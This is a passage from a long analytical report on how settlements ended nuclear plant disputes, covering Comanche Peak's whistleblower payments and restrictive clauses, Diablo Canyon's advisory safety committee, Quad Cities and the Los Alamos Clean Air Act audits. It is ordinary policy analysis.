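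The Commission's rule is reasonable in that, if a group could leave a hearing and return whenever it disliked the outcome, an operator would never know that the case was over. But CFUR replied that the Commission would hardly want every concerned citizen to join every case as a precaution against the lead group quitting, which also seems right. The intervenors had saved everyone hearing time by pooling their efforts, and the rule penalised the groups that stepped back.

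The fifth factor was almost impossible to satisfy after the dismissal, because any new hearing counts as a delay once no hearing is left. On the third factor, Johnson wrote that CFUR had not pointed to specific accomplishments or potential witnesses. The August petition did offer John Doe as a witness, and it described two concessions CFUR had won from the company, on releases of radioactive effluent and on the use of groundwater. The NRC could fairly count this factor against CFUR because the petition did not name the witness or detail his testimony, but the petition contained more than the opinion implies.

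Later petitioners also failed. In November 1991 Sandra Long Dow and Richard Dow asked the Commission to reopen the record, alleging hush money and false testimony. The Commission refused, in a decision reproduced with NRC's *Receipt of Petition for Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1992). It held that only a party can ask to reopen a case, though it conceded that the regulation does not say so. It added that the Dows had supplied no affidavits with their motion and had relied mostly on old documents. It sent their allegations about pipe supports to the NRC staff.

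These rulings left outsiders with no practical way back into the case. They had to become parties before they could reopen the record, and joining that late required good cause. A surprise settlement did not qualify. CASE, the only opponent that was still a party, had agreed to withdraw.

### Did the money decide the settlement?

CFUR also accused CASE of a conflict of interest. Lawyers for CASE, and a lawyer on its board, appeared to represent some of the whistleblowers who stood to share the $5.5 million. CFUR said those clients would not have received their large settlements unless CASE gave up the hearing. If that is right, the lawyers were advising one client on a decision that would benefit another financially. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader also raised a conflict-of-interest objection.

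About 50 whistleblowers were to share the money, according to the Texas Observer, or $110,000 each if split equally. The public could not see how they divided it. NRC staff wrote in a January 1990 letter, which CASE later attached to its filing with the commissioners, that to their knowledge the agreements settling Labor Department complaints were not public. CASE also helped choose who got paid, because TU Electric had agreed to negotiate with people CASE named as having assisted it.

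Some people within CASE objected to the settlement. Two board members, Barbara and David Boltz, who had worked closely with Ellis for eight years, resigned soon afterward, doubting that CASE would use any of its new rights beyond taking the $4.5 million. Members also demanded an accounting of the money. In *The Co-opting of CASE*, an article in The Nation, Aronson (1989) told other opponents of nuclear plants to treat the story as a warning.

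CASE called the accusations slander. It pointed out that the licensing board had attached both main agreements to its dismissal order, so neither was secret. It said the accusations came mainly from former lawyers at the Government Accountability Project who were angry that it had settled without their approval. CASE was right about the two agreements, but CFUR said it could get their terms only after the board had ruled, and the individual whistleblowers' settlements were not published.

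The Senate's nuclear regulation subcommittee, under John Breaux of Louisiana, held a hearing on 4 May 1989 on whether former workers had signed "silence-for-money" agreements, as *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (Korosec, 1989) reported that morning. CASE quoted Breaux as saying that CASE's agreement had satisfied his concerns and commending TU Electric for leaving the signers free to testify. The subcommittee referred other settlements to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute for lack of evidence but offered to reconsider if the NRC found more.

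In a more detailed review, the NRC staff read every release signed by former workers who had sued in a Texas court, every agreement that settled a Labor Department complaint at that time, and a sample of the releases from people CASE had named. They found no restrictive clauses, and the Labor Department settlements expressly stated that the workers could take safety concerns to the NRC. In 1993 the NRC's Office of Investigations also reported that it could not substantiate a hush-money allegation. That finding carries less weight because the investigators relied on documents and never managed to interview the person who had made the allegation.

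These findings are fairly good evidence that the 1988 payments did not stop anyone from talking to the NRC. They do not show whether the prospect of payment influenced CASE's decision to drop the hearing. The staff acknowledged the company had linked the two negotiations, but saw no safety issue because information still reached the NRC. CASE may well have settled anyway, since it was short of money and its engineers had approved the pipe-support plans. It could have answered the charge much more easily if the whistleblowers had been due their money whether or not the hearing went ahead.

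### The Macktal clause and the rule against buying silence

An earlier agreement at the same plant did restrict testimony. Joseph Macktal worked there as an electrician and electrical foreman for Brown & Root, the main construction contractor, from January 1985 to January 1986. In an affidavit filed with the NRC, he swore that the company fired him in retaliation for a letter he delivered to a general foreman. He complained to the Labor Department and settled on 2 January 1987, eighteen months before CASE did.

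Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000, according to The Post-Standard's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (1989), a reprint of a Washington Post story. The agreement barred him from volunteering as a witness in the Comanche Peak licensing hearings and required him to resist any subpoena. He later tried to have it cancelled, saying his lawyers had signed it against his will.

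The NRC at first saw no legal problem. In October 1988, Moore (1988), writing for the staff in *NRC Staff's Response to CFUR's First Supplement to Its Request for Hearing*, argued that Macktal could still write to the NRC, meet its employees or speak in public, and that he had to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena but did not have to disobey one. The Commission agreed in December, writing that it saw no violation of federal law or NRC rules.

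Under this reasoning, a private talk with NRC staff could substitute for sworn public testimony. Macktal had taken concerns to the staff in 1986, although he later admitted holding some back. In August 1987 the NRC mailed him an inspection report on the concerns he had raised, but it came back as undeliverable.

On 20 April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its comments on whether the agreement was legal and left that question to the Labor Department. A week later the NRC wrote to nuclear operators and their main suppliers, asking them to identify any agreements that kept people from raising safety concerns. The Post-Standard reported that the NRC called such terms "not acceptable" and warned of enforcement. The Senate hearing took place a week after the letter. On 14 November the Secretary of Labor ruled that Macktal's clause was void as against public policy. Macktal was now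 free to testify, but the licensing hearing had closed sixteen months earlier.

In 1990 the NRC put the ban into its own rules as section 50.7(f). Under that section, an agreement that affects someone's employment, including one that settles a Labor Department complaint, may not prohibit, restrict or otherwise discourage the employee from protected activity, such as giving the NRC information or testifying in its proceedings. The rule therefore closed the gap that the staff had accepted in 1988.

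Orr, Orr and colleagues (1992) alleged in *Supplement to Petition to Intervene and Request for Hearing*, a filing that Macktal joined, that CASE's own lawyers had signed his agreement. They also alleged that on 13 July 1988 lawyers for both CASE and TU Electric assured the licensing board that no restrictive settlements existed, even though another former worker, Lorenzo Polizzi, had signed one the month before. These are an opponent's claims, but the NRC staff separately confirmed that the Macktal and Polizzi agreements contained restrictive clauses, though it found that neither agreement was connected with the 1988 settlement. If the lawyers did give that assurance, the board closed the case on false information about a matter directly relevant to the harassment issue.

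The employment rule also leaves out a plant's co-owners, who can have valuable evidence. TU Electric had three minority co-owners at Comanche Peak, all in litigation with it over the plant. One of them, Brazos Electric, told the licensing board in 1987 of 17 areas in which it said TU Electric had misrepresented the facts. TU Electric bought out all three between February 1988 and March 1989 for about $918 million in total, according to figures Orr and colleagues took from its securities filings. Its agreement with another co-owner, Tex-La, barred Tex-La's employees, lawyers and consultants from helping any third party in proceedings on the plant's licence. The money mostly paid for the co-owners' shares of the plant rather than for silence. Section 50.7(f) as written would probably not cover the Tex-La agreement, because a contract between two companies does not look like an employment agreement.

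### Whether a hearing would have served the public better

Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, made the general case against settling in *Against Settlement* (1984). He argued that the poorer side often settles because it cannot afford to continue litigating, that the people who sign for a group may lack real authority to speak for it, and that a judge who later has to enforce a settlement has no findings of fact to work from. His deepest objection was that courts exist to interpret and apply public law as well as to resolve disputes, so a settlement can end the parties' dispute without resolving the legal question in which the public has a stake.

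Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss expected too much of courts and undervalued agreements people reach on their own. Practitioners argue that hearings are slow, expensive and unlikely to stop a licence. Billie Garde, CASE's lawyer, told the Texas Observer that it was "frankly impossible to ultimately prevail" for anyone whose real aim was to stop a plant.

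Comanche Peak only partly supports Fiss's point about money. CASE was poor, but TU Electric had more to fear from delay. The cost of the hearing had also driven out ACORN and CFUR long before anyone settled, and a few more years of litigation would have strained CASE further.

His argument about consent fits much better. CASE could make promises only for itself, yet by signing the settlement it ended a proceeding that rested partly on other groups' contentions. CFUR had asked about CASE's plans and received a misleading answer. Betty Brink, CFUR's spokesperson, complained that the settlement had "shut off public access to information about the plant".

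That complaint goes too far, because the NRC kept publishing inspection reports. Lacy reports in *Comanche Peak Update* that during tests in April 1989, faulty valves sent 9,000 gallons of scalding water into pipes not designed for it. CFUR obtained the NRC's critical report that summer, and the agency took enforcement action over the valve failures in January 1990. But CFUR could not question the plant's managers under oath about the valves, or ask a board to rule on them before the plant got its licence.

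The hearing might also have determined whether TU Electric had a corporate policy of building the plant in violation of NRC requirements, a question that inspections handle badly. In October 1986 the board had agreed to hear a contention that the company had such a policy and that its delays came from correcting the results. Orr and colleagues quoted a November 1987 order under which the board would assume a historical breakdown in quality assurance "unless shown otherwise in the course of the hearing", so the company would have started that part of the case at a disadvantage. After the settlement, no judge decided whether the policy had existed or whether the company had abandoned it. When Orr and colleagues raised nearly the same contention about Unit 2 in 1992, they had no ruling on the first version to build on. The NRC recorded that the board rejected the two Orrs' petition because it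 lacked an admissible contention.

Garde's point about stopping plants is probably correct, but stopping a plant is the wrong test of a hearing's value. The licensing board's 1983 ruling had already led to huge repairs without finally denying a licence. A decision on the company's conduct could have been useful in the same way, even if the board had then approved the plant.

### What better drafting could repair

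CFUR's most avoidable problem was the timetable. CFUR estimated that it needed 30 to 60 days to prepare a case, but the board dismissed the proceedings twelve days after the announcement. The parties could have notified every former intervenor and asked the board to wait 60 days. Because the plant was still unfinished, this would have done TU Electric very little harm.

Before the board acted, the parties could also have published the settlement, every side agreement and the total paid to each group of claimants, while keeping the names of individual whistleblowers private. The board heard public comments on 13 July but dismissed the case the same day. A right to comment is more useful if the parties or the board must answer the main objections in writing before the case closes.

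Under different settlement terms, TU Electric could have made the whistleblowers' payments independent of the hearing, with separate lawyers for the whistleblowers and for CASE. A ban on restrictive clauses could have covered co-owners and consultants as well as employees. CASE could have put the documents it obtained through discovery in a public archive, subject to limits for trade secrets and privacy, so that a later petitioner could use them.

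Getting an operator to accept a successor would be harder. TU Electric could have promised not to oppose another group that asked to take over the quality assurance contention within the notice period, although the board would still have had to admit that group. But an operator settles largely to end the hearing, and it would offer much less if someone else could take over the case. CASE would then have had to accept worse monitoring terms to keep the hearing open for CFUR, and its own members might reasonably have objected.

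A settlement cannot provide a reasoned decision, however well it is drafted. The parties can write down agreed facts, but they choose the wording, and TU Electric later explained away its admission of "deficiencies". The board could have kept one issue open, such as harassment, and ruled on it despite the settlement, but a proper ruling would have required witnesses and a hearing.

A settlement also sets no precedent on the issues it closes, so no later board could cite Comanche Peak on whether a company's past policies should count against its licence. The case's precedent was the ruling against CFUR, which shows that citizens' groups cannot safely rely on an ally to keep a hearing open.

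## What has a permanent expert committee added at Diablo Canyon?

On 27 June 1988, the day before CASE signed its settlement in Texas, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and two California state offices announced a settlement over another expensive nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, on the coast about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The dispute was over who would pay for the plant. NRC licensing was not at issue, because the two reactors had been in commercial operation since 1985 and 1986. Paragraph 16 of the settlement's 17 paragraphs provided for the safety committee.

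The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee still meets, whereas CASE's role as a monitor lasted five years. The California committee has continued after the settlement that created it ended, and PG&E tried to abolish it without success. It has never had the power to order PG&E to do anything.

### A settlement about money

When PG&E announced the plant in 1963, it expected to build both units for about $320 million, but they cost $5.5 billion. The company asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets electricity rates, to let it recover the whole amount from customers. The CPUC's Division of Ratepayer Advocates, which represents customers, argued that PG&E had spent only $1.1 billion prudently and should not recover the rest. The state Attorney General, John Van de Kamp, sided with the division.

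Much of the disputed cost stemmed from earthquake risk. PG&E had designed the plant without an offshore survey that would have found the Hosgri Fault, about three miles away, and in 1976 the NRC made the company re-evaluate the design for much stronger shaking. PG&E later found that its engineers had confused the layouts of the two units, which are mirror images. The advocates blamed this error for a design review and repairs costing $2.4 billion. PG&E estimated the error's cost at about $100 million.

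The parties announced the settlement on the day the hearing was due to open, after four years of preparation. They agreed that instead of recovering its construction costs in the usual way, PG&E would charge customers for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced, starting at 7.8 cents, until the agreement ended in 2015 for Unit 1 and 2016 for Unit 2. If the plant ran badly, PG&E would lose money, with only a limited minimum payment to offset the loss. PG&E's chairman, Richard Clarke, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Diablo Canyon Pact Calls for PG&E to Pay Full Cost* (1988): "We'd rather have the operations uncertainty than the litigation uncertainty".

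The advocates and the Attorney General estimated that the deal was worth $2 billion to customers. They assumed that the plant would produce 58 percent of its maximum output over the life of the agreement. CPUC's *Decision 88-12-083* (1988), which approved the settlement that December, accepted this assumption but expressed doubt about it. If the plant produced 70 percent, which was within the range PG&E expected, the benefit would shrink to about $500 million.

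As at Comanche Peak, the public never got a ruling on the company's past conduct. The commissioners found only that each side had enough evidence to win. But they took almost six months to examine the settlement, compared with twelve days in Texas. They held public hearings, heard opponents' witnesses, and let lawyers cross-examine the people defending the deal. They also found two opponents eligible to claim their costs, including San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that had followed safety at the plant closely. The opponents had less influence over the terms, because any material change would have voided the agreement.

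### Why the pricing raised a safety question

Under traditional regulation, a utility collects its reasonable costs plus a return on its investment, usually without regard to how well a plant runs. Under the settlement, a shutdown cost PG&E money immediately. For Unit 1, with a capacity of 1,073 megawatts, the lost revenue at the opening price was:

1,073,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × $0.078 ≈ $2 million a day

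Opponents argued that this would tempt PG&E to put off maintenance and avoid safety shutdowns, especially for faults that did not affect output. The company would also have to pay for new safety equipment out of the plant's revenue, whereas customers would normally have paid for it. The commissioners thought the arrangement would instead encourage PG&E to run the plant safely, because the company's future would depend on it. A serious violation could lead the NRC to close the plant, and PG&E would bear the loss.

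Each argument applies to a different kind of fault. PG&E had a strong financial reason to replace a worn pump that might stop the reactor next month. It had much less financial reason to maintain equipment that would matter only after a large earthquake, since neglect might cost it nothing for decades. The threat of an NRC shutdown helps with the second kind of fault only if somebody notices the fault. The best argument for the committee is that it could notice such faults, and this argument does not assume that PG&E's managers were reckless. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the committee was meant to stop PG&E from skimping on maintenance as it increased production.

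### What the committee could do

The settlement gave the committee three members, who served staggered three-year terms. The Governor, the Attorney General and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appointed one member. Members had to have knowledge of and experience with nuclear power facilities.

PG&E, the CPUC's president and the dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, chose the candidates together. For each vacancy after the first year, they had to agree on three names, and the sitting member counted as an extra candidate. If they could not agree, each proposed two people and could strike one of the four names on the other two lists. PG&E could always remove one candidate it disliked, but it could not choose who was appointed. The commissioners had considered withdrawing from the nominations, but they stayed after PG&E urged them to.

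The committee's main rights were as follows:

- It could ask for quarterly records on automatic shutdowns, significant events, use of the safety systems, radiation exposure and industrial accidents, along with other reports relevant to safety.
- It could examine the site once a year, and could visit again, after giving notice, to look into an issue raised by the quarterly records.
- It could hire its own consultants.
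- It sent its annual report and recommendations to PG&E, which had 45 days to reply in writing. The reply became part of the report, which then went to the CPUC, the Governor, the Attorney General and the Energy Commission.

The committee and its members could not direct PG&E's staff or make unannounced inspections. If PG&E rejected a recommendation, any of the four state recipients could file a section 2.206 petition asking the NRC to impose it, and PG&E could oppose the petition. A governor's petition might get more attention than CASE's did in 1990, but the NRC would still decide whether to grant it.

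The duty to reply is useful because PG&E had to put any refusal in writing, in a document that senior state officials would receive. An outside expert could then judge its reasons. But unless someone follows up, a company can satisfy the duty with a polite and empty answer.

PG&E could also mark business information as confidential. If a majority of the committee disagreed, the dispute went to binding arbitration, so PG&E could not decide alone what the committee could publish.

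The first year's budget was $500,000, about what Unit 1 earned in six hours at full power. CPUC's *Resolution E-3152* (1989) set each member's pay at an $8,000 annual retainer, $500 per meeting, and $200 an hour for other work beyond 40 hours a year. PG&E paid the bills and recovered the money from customers. It could also audit the committee's accounts, including whether the fees were reasonable, an uncomfortable power for a company to have over its monitor. But the CPUC set the rates of pay and the settlement set the budget, so PG&E could not cut either to punish a critical report.

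### The charge that the committee was ineffective

Every group that opposed the settlement also opposed the committee. Mothers for Peace told the CPUC that the committee would mislead people into thinking someone was protecting them, and was therefore "worse than having no Safety Committee". Opponents also objected that the NRC already had sole authority over nuclear safety and that politicians would choose the members. The commissioners replied that the committee would be "as good or as bad as the dedication of its members", and that local groups would stay alert anyway.

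The new prices applied from July 1988, but the committee did not yet exist. In April 1989 Mothers for Peace and Rochelle Becker, who represented the group and herself before the CPUC, asked the commissioners to suspend the performance-based payments until the committee was working. They said that PG&E was running the plant at more than 93 percent of capacity. They also cited an NRC report of three apparent safety violations, which they blamed partly on the committee's absence. That December they asked for a finding that no committee had existed in 1989 and that they had done its job themselves.

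PG&E did have a financial incentive to increase output. At 1989 prices, each extra percentage point of output over a year was worth roughly $16 million, about 30 times the committee's annual budget. But three apparent violations at a plant with no committee do not show that a committee would have prevented them.

The commissioners denied both petitions on 11 April 1990. In CPUC's *Decision 90-04-008* (1990), they explained that finding qualified people took time and that the settlement allowed a start as late as July 1990. The committee already had two members, enough to operate. William Kastenberg, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had studied reactor accidents. Warren Owen was an executive vice president of Duke Power, a utility with its own nuclear plants. The two men were planning a public meeting for May.

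This answered the complaint about delay but not its main point, that PG&E had collected the new prices for about 17 months before the committee had a quorum. The parties could have avoided the gap by starting the new prices only after the first two appointments, which would have given PG&E a strong reason to help fill the seats quickly.

Mothers for Peace, Becker and another group, Life on Planet Earth, went further in their next petition and asked the commissioners to suspend the pricing and disband the committee, which they said was ineffective. The commissioners refused in October 1991 and again concluded that the committee was beneficial, according to a 2007 CPUC decision. That conclusion deserves limited weight because the CPUC had approved the committee and helped nominate its members, so it was partly judging its own work.

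### How the committee outlived the settlement

In 1997 the CPUC replaced the plant's pricing and ended the 1988 settlement except for the committee, which it kept "until further order" with a budget of $673,077 for 1996 that would rise by 1.5 percent a year. The case for the committee no longer rested on the incentive to run the plant hard. But the committee had also lost the protection of a contract, and the CPUC could now end it with another order.

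PG&E later proposed doing this in a rate case. The case ended in 2004 with a stipulation that kept the committee, changed how its members were appointed, and made it responsible for public outreach. Mothers for Peace, which had wanted the committee gone thirteen years earlier, signed the stipulation alongside PG&E, the Energy Commission, consumer advocates and the committee itself. The group may have come to value the committee, or simply preferred a weak monitor to none, but either way its earlier claim that the committee was worse than nothing had become much less convincing.

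The CPUC wrote these changes into a new charter in 2007, along with clearer rules on conflicts of interest and confidential information. PG&E did not oppose the charter. The commissioners stressed that it did not alter the committee's relationship with the company or the NRC.

The committee gained its firmest protection in September 2022, when California passed Senate Bill 846 to let the plant run longer than planned. The California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1* now keeps the committee in place at least until the plant has closed and all its spent fuel is in dry storage. It also requires the CPUC to fund the committee well enough to attract experts, and PG&E, or any later licensee, to respond to each of the committee's annual reports. A draft of the CPUC's *Resolution E-5399* (2025) sets out the current rules on membership and pay.

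| Feature | 1988–89 terms | Rules by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates chosen by | CPUC president, Berkeley dean and PG&E | CPUC president, from open applications and after public comment |
| Appointed by | Governor, Attorney General and Energy Commission chair | The same three officials |
| Pay | $8,000 retainer, $500 a meeting, $200 an hour beyond 40 hours | $10,800 retainer, $270 an hour for meetings and for other work beyond 40 hours |
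| Main source of money | PG&E's customers | Customers of PG&E and other electricity suppliers |
| Final report sent to | CPUC, Governor, Attorney General and Energy Commission | The same four, plus the Legislature and the NRC |
| Power to order changes | None | None |

The largest improvement is that PG&E no longer helps pick its own monitors. The rules also bar anyone who has supported or opposed the company as a witness or intervenor in licensing or CPUC cases about the plant. This keeps out PG&E's hired experts, but also the people who may know its failings best. An opponent who had fought the plant in a hearing could not hold a seat like the one CASE had on TU Electric's safety committee.

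### Who serves, and what they do

One seat came up in 2025, for the Attorney General to fill. The CPUC's president put forward three people:

- Robert Budnitz, the sitting member, had served since 2007. He is a physicist and former senior NRC official who coordinated the technical side of its inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.
- Michael Quinn had worked in the nuclear industry for more than 45 years and taught NRC inspectors how to evaluate safety culture.
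- Raluca Scarlat, a nuclear engineering professor at Berkeley, specialised in chemistry, materials and reactor safety.

Public commenters on the candidates did not divide along the usual lines. A member of Mothers for Peace supported Quinn, the industry veteran. Two people objected to Budnitz over his behaviour at an October 2024 meeting and an apparent lack of objectivity, while a pro-nuclear group wanted him to stay. Scarlat was a member by October 2026. In January 2026 the CPUC had also invited applications for the Governor's seat, for a term from July 2026 to June 2029 (CPUC, 2026).

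The committee usually holds three public meetings a year, and its members and consultants visit the plant between them. Its lawyer, Robert Rathie, said in KCBX's *A public meeting in Avila Beach will focus on Diablo Canyon* (2026) that many of the items it investigates come from people who attend. At the February 2026 meeting, PG&E was due to explain a leak in a Unit 1 feedwater heater, and the committee was due to review the status of its past recommendations. KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026) described a consultant's report on Neutron, an AI search tool that plant staff had used regularly since August 2025. The consultant, Richard McWhorter, saw no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review the company's AI plans often.

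These meetings restore a little of what the public loses when there is no hearing. Residents can raise a problem, and experts with access to the plant can look into it. After the NRC denied Mothers for Peace's petition to shut the plant over earthquake risk, the group took its case to the committee in June 2025, according to its newsletter (Mothers for Peace, 2025). A year later, NRC inspectors came to a committee meeting to present their 2025 assessment, which had found nothing above very low safety significance, and took questions from residents. But nobody at these meetings has to answer under oath, and the committee cannot rule against PG&E or the NRC.

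Its members can also speak with an authority that local campaigners lack. Mothers for Peace had once called the committee an empty gesture, but in July 2025 it cited one of the members, Budnitz, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about federal plans to cut nuclear regulations (Mothers for Peace, 2025). Budnitz was concerned that the measures could weaken the NRC's oversight of Diablo Canyon.

The committee had produced its 34th annual report by January 2025, but the number of reports is weak evidence about safety. A list of recommendations that PG&E had not already planned to carry out, with the changes it made at the plant in response and their dates, would be better evidence. Even that list would miss problems that PG&E fixed because it knew the committee would ask about them.

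### The steel in Unit 1's reactor vessel

The recent dispute over embrittlement shows how slowly the committee's advice can take effect. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle. A brittle vessel is more likely to crack if cold water rushes in during an emergency, and a plant has no spare vessel. Operators therefore keep capsules of sample steel inside the vessel and remove them at intervals for testing.

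PG&E withdrew one of these, Capsule B, from Unit 1 in spring 2025. Mothers for Peace complained in its newsletter that this had taken 20 years. The committee existed throughout that time and could have recommended an earlier test, but it could not have required one.

PG&E announced in *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability* (2026) that the tests confirmed the plant could run safely through 2045. It cited earlier analyses of both vessels and a new independent analysis of Unit 1. PG&E had an interest in that conclusion because it was seeking 20 more years of operation.

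KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (23 October 2026) reports that the committee examined the data with help from its own expert, Mark Kirk. Scarlat called for more checks. Supporters had backed her appointment partly because of her background in materials, noting that material degradation was a current issue at the plant. An expert committee can question the company's analysis on technical grounds, which a citizens' group usually cannot do.

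The committee's formal recommendations usually go into its annual report, and PG&E replies in writing. State officials can then take an unresolved recommendation to the NRC. But Santibañez-Molina (2026) reported in July, in *Public forum on the future of Diablo Canyon Power Plant held Thursday*, that the NRC had approved operation through 2045. The October review came months after that approval, so the NRC would have to reopen a question about a plant it had just cleared to run.

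The committee may have more influence with the state government. The plant still lacked state approval in July, and PG&E had said in February that the Legislature would make the final decision. The company wanted an answer during 2026 because buying fuel takes about two years. The annual reporting cycle does not guarantee that legislators will have the committee's advice on the vessel, and PG&E's reply, before they vote.

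## How have weapons laboratories, closing reactors, mines and chemical plants used such agreements?

Opponents of other facilities have bargained for monitoring quite unlike Diablo Canyon's advisory committee. At the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois, they settled for a new cooling system and relied on the utilities to report on themselves. At Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, an independent auditor inspected the site and the plaintiffs' experts checked the auditor's work. At a closed reactor in Massachusetts and a planned uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico, state officials dropped their objections in return for limits they could enforce.

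All four are nuclear sites, where courts and agencies kept good records of what the parties agreed. Mining and chemical companies have made similar agreements, including the 2000 Good Neighbor Agreement at the Stillwater mine in Montana and Rhône-Poulenc's 1992 agreement in Texas. The nuclear cases are weak evidence about how well the mining and chemical agreements worked.

### Quad Cities: a new cooling system instead of a monitor

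In 1971 the State of Illinois, a conservation group called the Izaak Walton League and a branch of the United Auto Workers were suing the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, over two new reactors on the Mississippi River. They won preliminary injunctions. The utilities that owned the plant wanted to test both reactors before electricity demand peaked in the summer of 1972, so they had good reason to settle quickly.

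The agreement, dated 27 March 1972 and reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Izaak Walton League of America v. Schlesinger* (1972), depended on the plaintiffs getting the injunctions lifted and the suits dismissed by the next day. In return, the utilities promised to build a spray canal, which cools the plant's warm water in the open air so that the plant can reuse it instead of releasing it into the river. Half of the system had to be working by May 1974 and the rest a year later.

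The plaintiffs got no right to enter or audit the plant. Once the canal was running, the utilities had to tell the plaintiffs within ten business days whenever the plant had operated without it, and say why and for how long. The permitted reasons included a threat to public safety from using the canal. The utilities would decide whether such a threat existed, at least until the two sides agreed on criteria a year later.

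This was probably enough for this promise, because anyone can see whether a company has built a canal, and the utilities also agreed to have the requirement written into a state commission's environmental orders if the commission approved. Notices of this kind would protect much less against a fault that nobody outside the plant could see.

Besides giving up their lawsuits, the plaintiffs agreed to support the utilities' applications for permits and licences, with written statements and testimony if the utilities asked. CASE, by contrast, stayed free to criticise Comanche Peak.

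### What the plaintiffs bargained for at Los Alamos

Under the Clean Air Act, radioactive emissions from a US Energy Department site may not give any member of the public a dose above 10 millirem a year. A year at that limit adds a fatal cancer risk of about 4 in a million, based on the official risk factor that Makhijani and Arends quote in *Los Alamos Undergoes Clean Air Act Audits*. The rule also specifies how a site must measure or estimate its emissions. The dispute at Los Alamos was mostly about whether the laboratory could prove it was under the limit.

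The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found the laboratory in violation in 1991. The laboratory had reduced its estimated dose by assuming, without EPA approval, that buildings shielded people from some of the radiation. Arjun Makhijani and Joni Arends write that the required method would have put the dose above 10 millirem. Their account comes from the plaintiffs' side. Makhijani was the plaintiffs' technical expert, and Arends worked for Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety (CCNS), the Santa Fe group that sued the Energy Department and the laboratory's director in 1994.

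In April 1996 the court ruled partly for CCNS, after the Energy Department admitted that 31 of the laboratory's 33 major exhaust stacks did not meet the rule when CCNS asked for judgment. The department said it reached full compliance that June, but CCNS disputed this.

CCNS was in a much stronger position than most opponents who settle, because it already had a ruling that the operator had broken the law. CCNS says in *Facts About the Consent Decree Settling the Clean Air Act Lawsuit* that the department faced $2.5 billion in possible penalties and the shutdown of many facilities. The department argued that Congress had never made it liable for such penalties, so the true figure might have been zero. By settling, CCNS avoided the risk of losing on that point but gave up the chance to prove that the violations were deliberate. Its program director said in CCNS (1997) that whistleblowers had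 given testimony to that effect.

The parties filed the proposed consent decree on 14 January 1997, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Lodging of Consent Decree and Settlement Agreement* (1997). The Clean Air Act gave the public at least 30 days to comment and required the government to consider the comments before giving final consent. The decree took effect in March.

The full text of the decree, which CCNS published, set up the monitoring as follows:

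- **The auditor.** The decree named John Till, whose firm was the Risk Assessment Corporation (RAC). Nobody on his team could have had a significant earlier relationship with the laboratory or CCNS.
- **The audits.** Till would carry out two audits and decide whether to hold a third. A fourth would follow only if the third found substantive deficiencies that he believed needed correcting.
- **Access.** The department had to open facilities and raw data to the team promptly on request, subject to security rules. CCNS received free copies of every document copied for the auditor.
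- **Money.** The department paid into an account run by the Justice Department, which paid the auditor. The decree capped the four audits at $300,000, $200,000, $150,000 and $50,000.
- **Disputes.** The parties had up to ten working days for informal talks, after which either could go to the judge. Neither could interfere with the audits.

A later part of the decree, which appears in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *DOE/CCNS Consent Decree & Settlement Agreement*, also required the department to pay CCNS's reasonable costs of checking the audits, including its experts' fees. CCNS hired the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a research group led by Makhijani that had been CCNS's expert in the lawsuit. The decree barred IEER from joining the audit team. IEER could comment on everything but had no power to make decisions.

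The audit findings were not binding, so if Till found a violation, the laboratory could lawfully disagree and carry on. CCNS had released its claims for violations between March 1990 and the start of the decree, but from 90 days after the first audit it could sue over new violations, using the audit report as evidence. The threat of a lawsuit gave the laboratory a practical reason to fix what Till found.

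The department also made several smaller promises. It paid $150,000 to the US Treasury and $450,000 to a public health programme at the University of New Mexico, ran extra air-sampling stations for five years, and set up a store of radiation detectors that trained local residents could borrow.

### The first audit and the laboratory's response

The first audit began on 23 June 1997. On 24 July, CCNS announced that Till had shut it down because he would not accept demands that would have limited its scope. This account comes from one party's press release, CCNS's *Independent Auditor Cancels LANL Audit because of DOE Interference* (1997), and the audit did resume. Also on 24 July, CCNS filed two court motions, accusing the department of going back on its agreement to pay for IEER's work and of buying detectors that could not test soil or water. CCNS could return to court less than six months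 after settling because the decree had kept the judge involved.

In May 1998, midway through the audit, Till released a partial draft so that repairs could start. It concluded that the laboratory had not complied with the Clean Air Act in 1996. The main problem was record-keeping. The laboratory had hundreds of minor sources without continuous monitors and estimated their emissions from the radioactive material each one used, but it could not show what material had been in some buildings. The auditors also found that nobody had independently checked the calculations and that the laboratory had not worked out how many particles were lost inside the tubes of three air-sampling systems.

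The audit then ran short of money. CCNS (1998) announced in October that it was asking the court to make the department pay for the rest. Till explained that nobody could have known the cost in advance because the audit was the first of its kind. CCNS's lawyer suggested that the department did not want the auditors to finish after such a damaging draft. But the decree capped the first audit at $300,000, so CCNS had a weak claim if Till had already spent that much. According to Makhijani and Franke (2000), in *Monitoring Report of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research*, Till asked for more resources and did not get them, and some issues had to wait for the second audit. The work was expensive partly because the laboratory kept poor records, so the fixed budget protected the department from the cost of its own failure.

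In his final report, published in November 1999, Till confirmed the violation but judged that the laboratory had probably not exceeded the 10-millirem limit. IEER agreed about the violation but thought the judgment about the dose was premature, because the auditors had not calculated how uncertain their estimates were.

One of IEER's examples was a jogger passing a stack during a short release. The standard method averages emissions over a year and calculates the dose to the most exposed person at a fixed place, such as a home or office. For one release, Till's team calculated that a passer-by could receive 0.23 to 0.35 millirem, more than 100 times the dose the laboratory had reported from that source for its most exposed person. IEER calculated a 3 percent chance that someone directly downwind would receive more than 10 millirem. The two teams did not reconcile these figures in the first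 audit, but the example showed that the standard method could miss the person most at risk.

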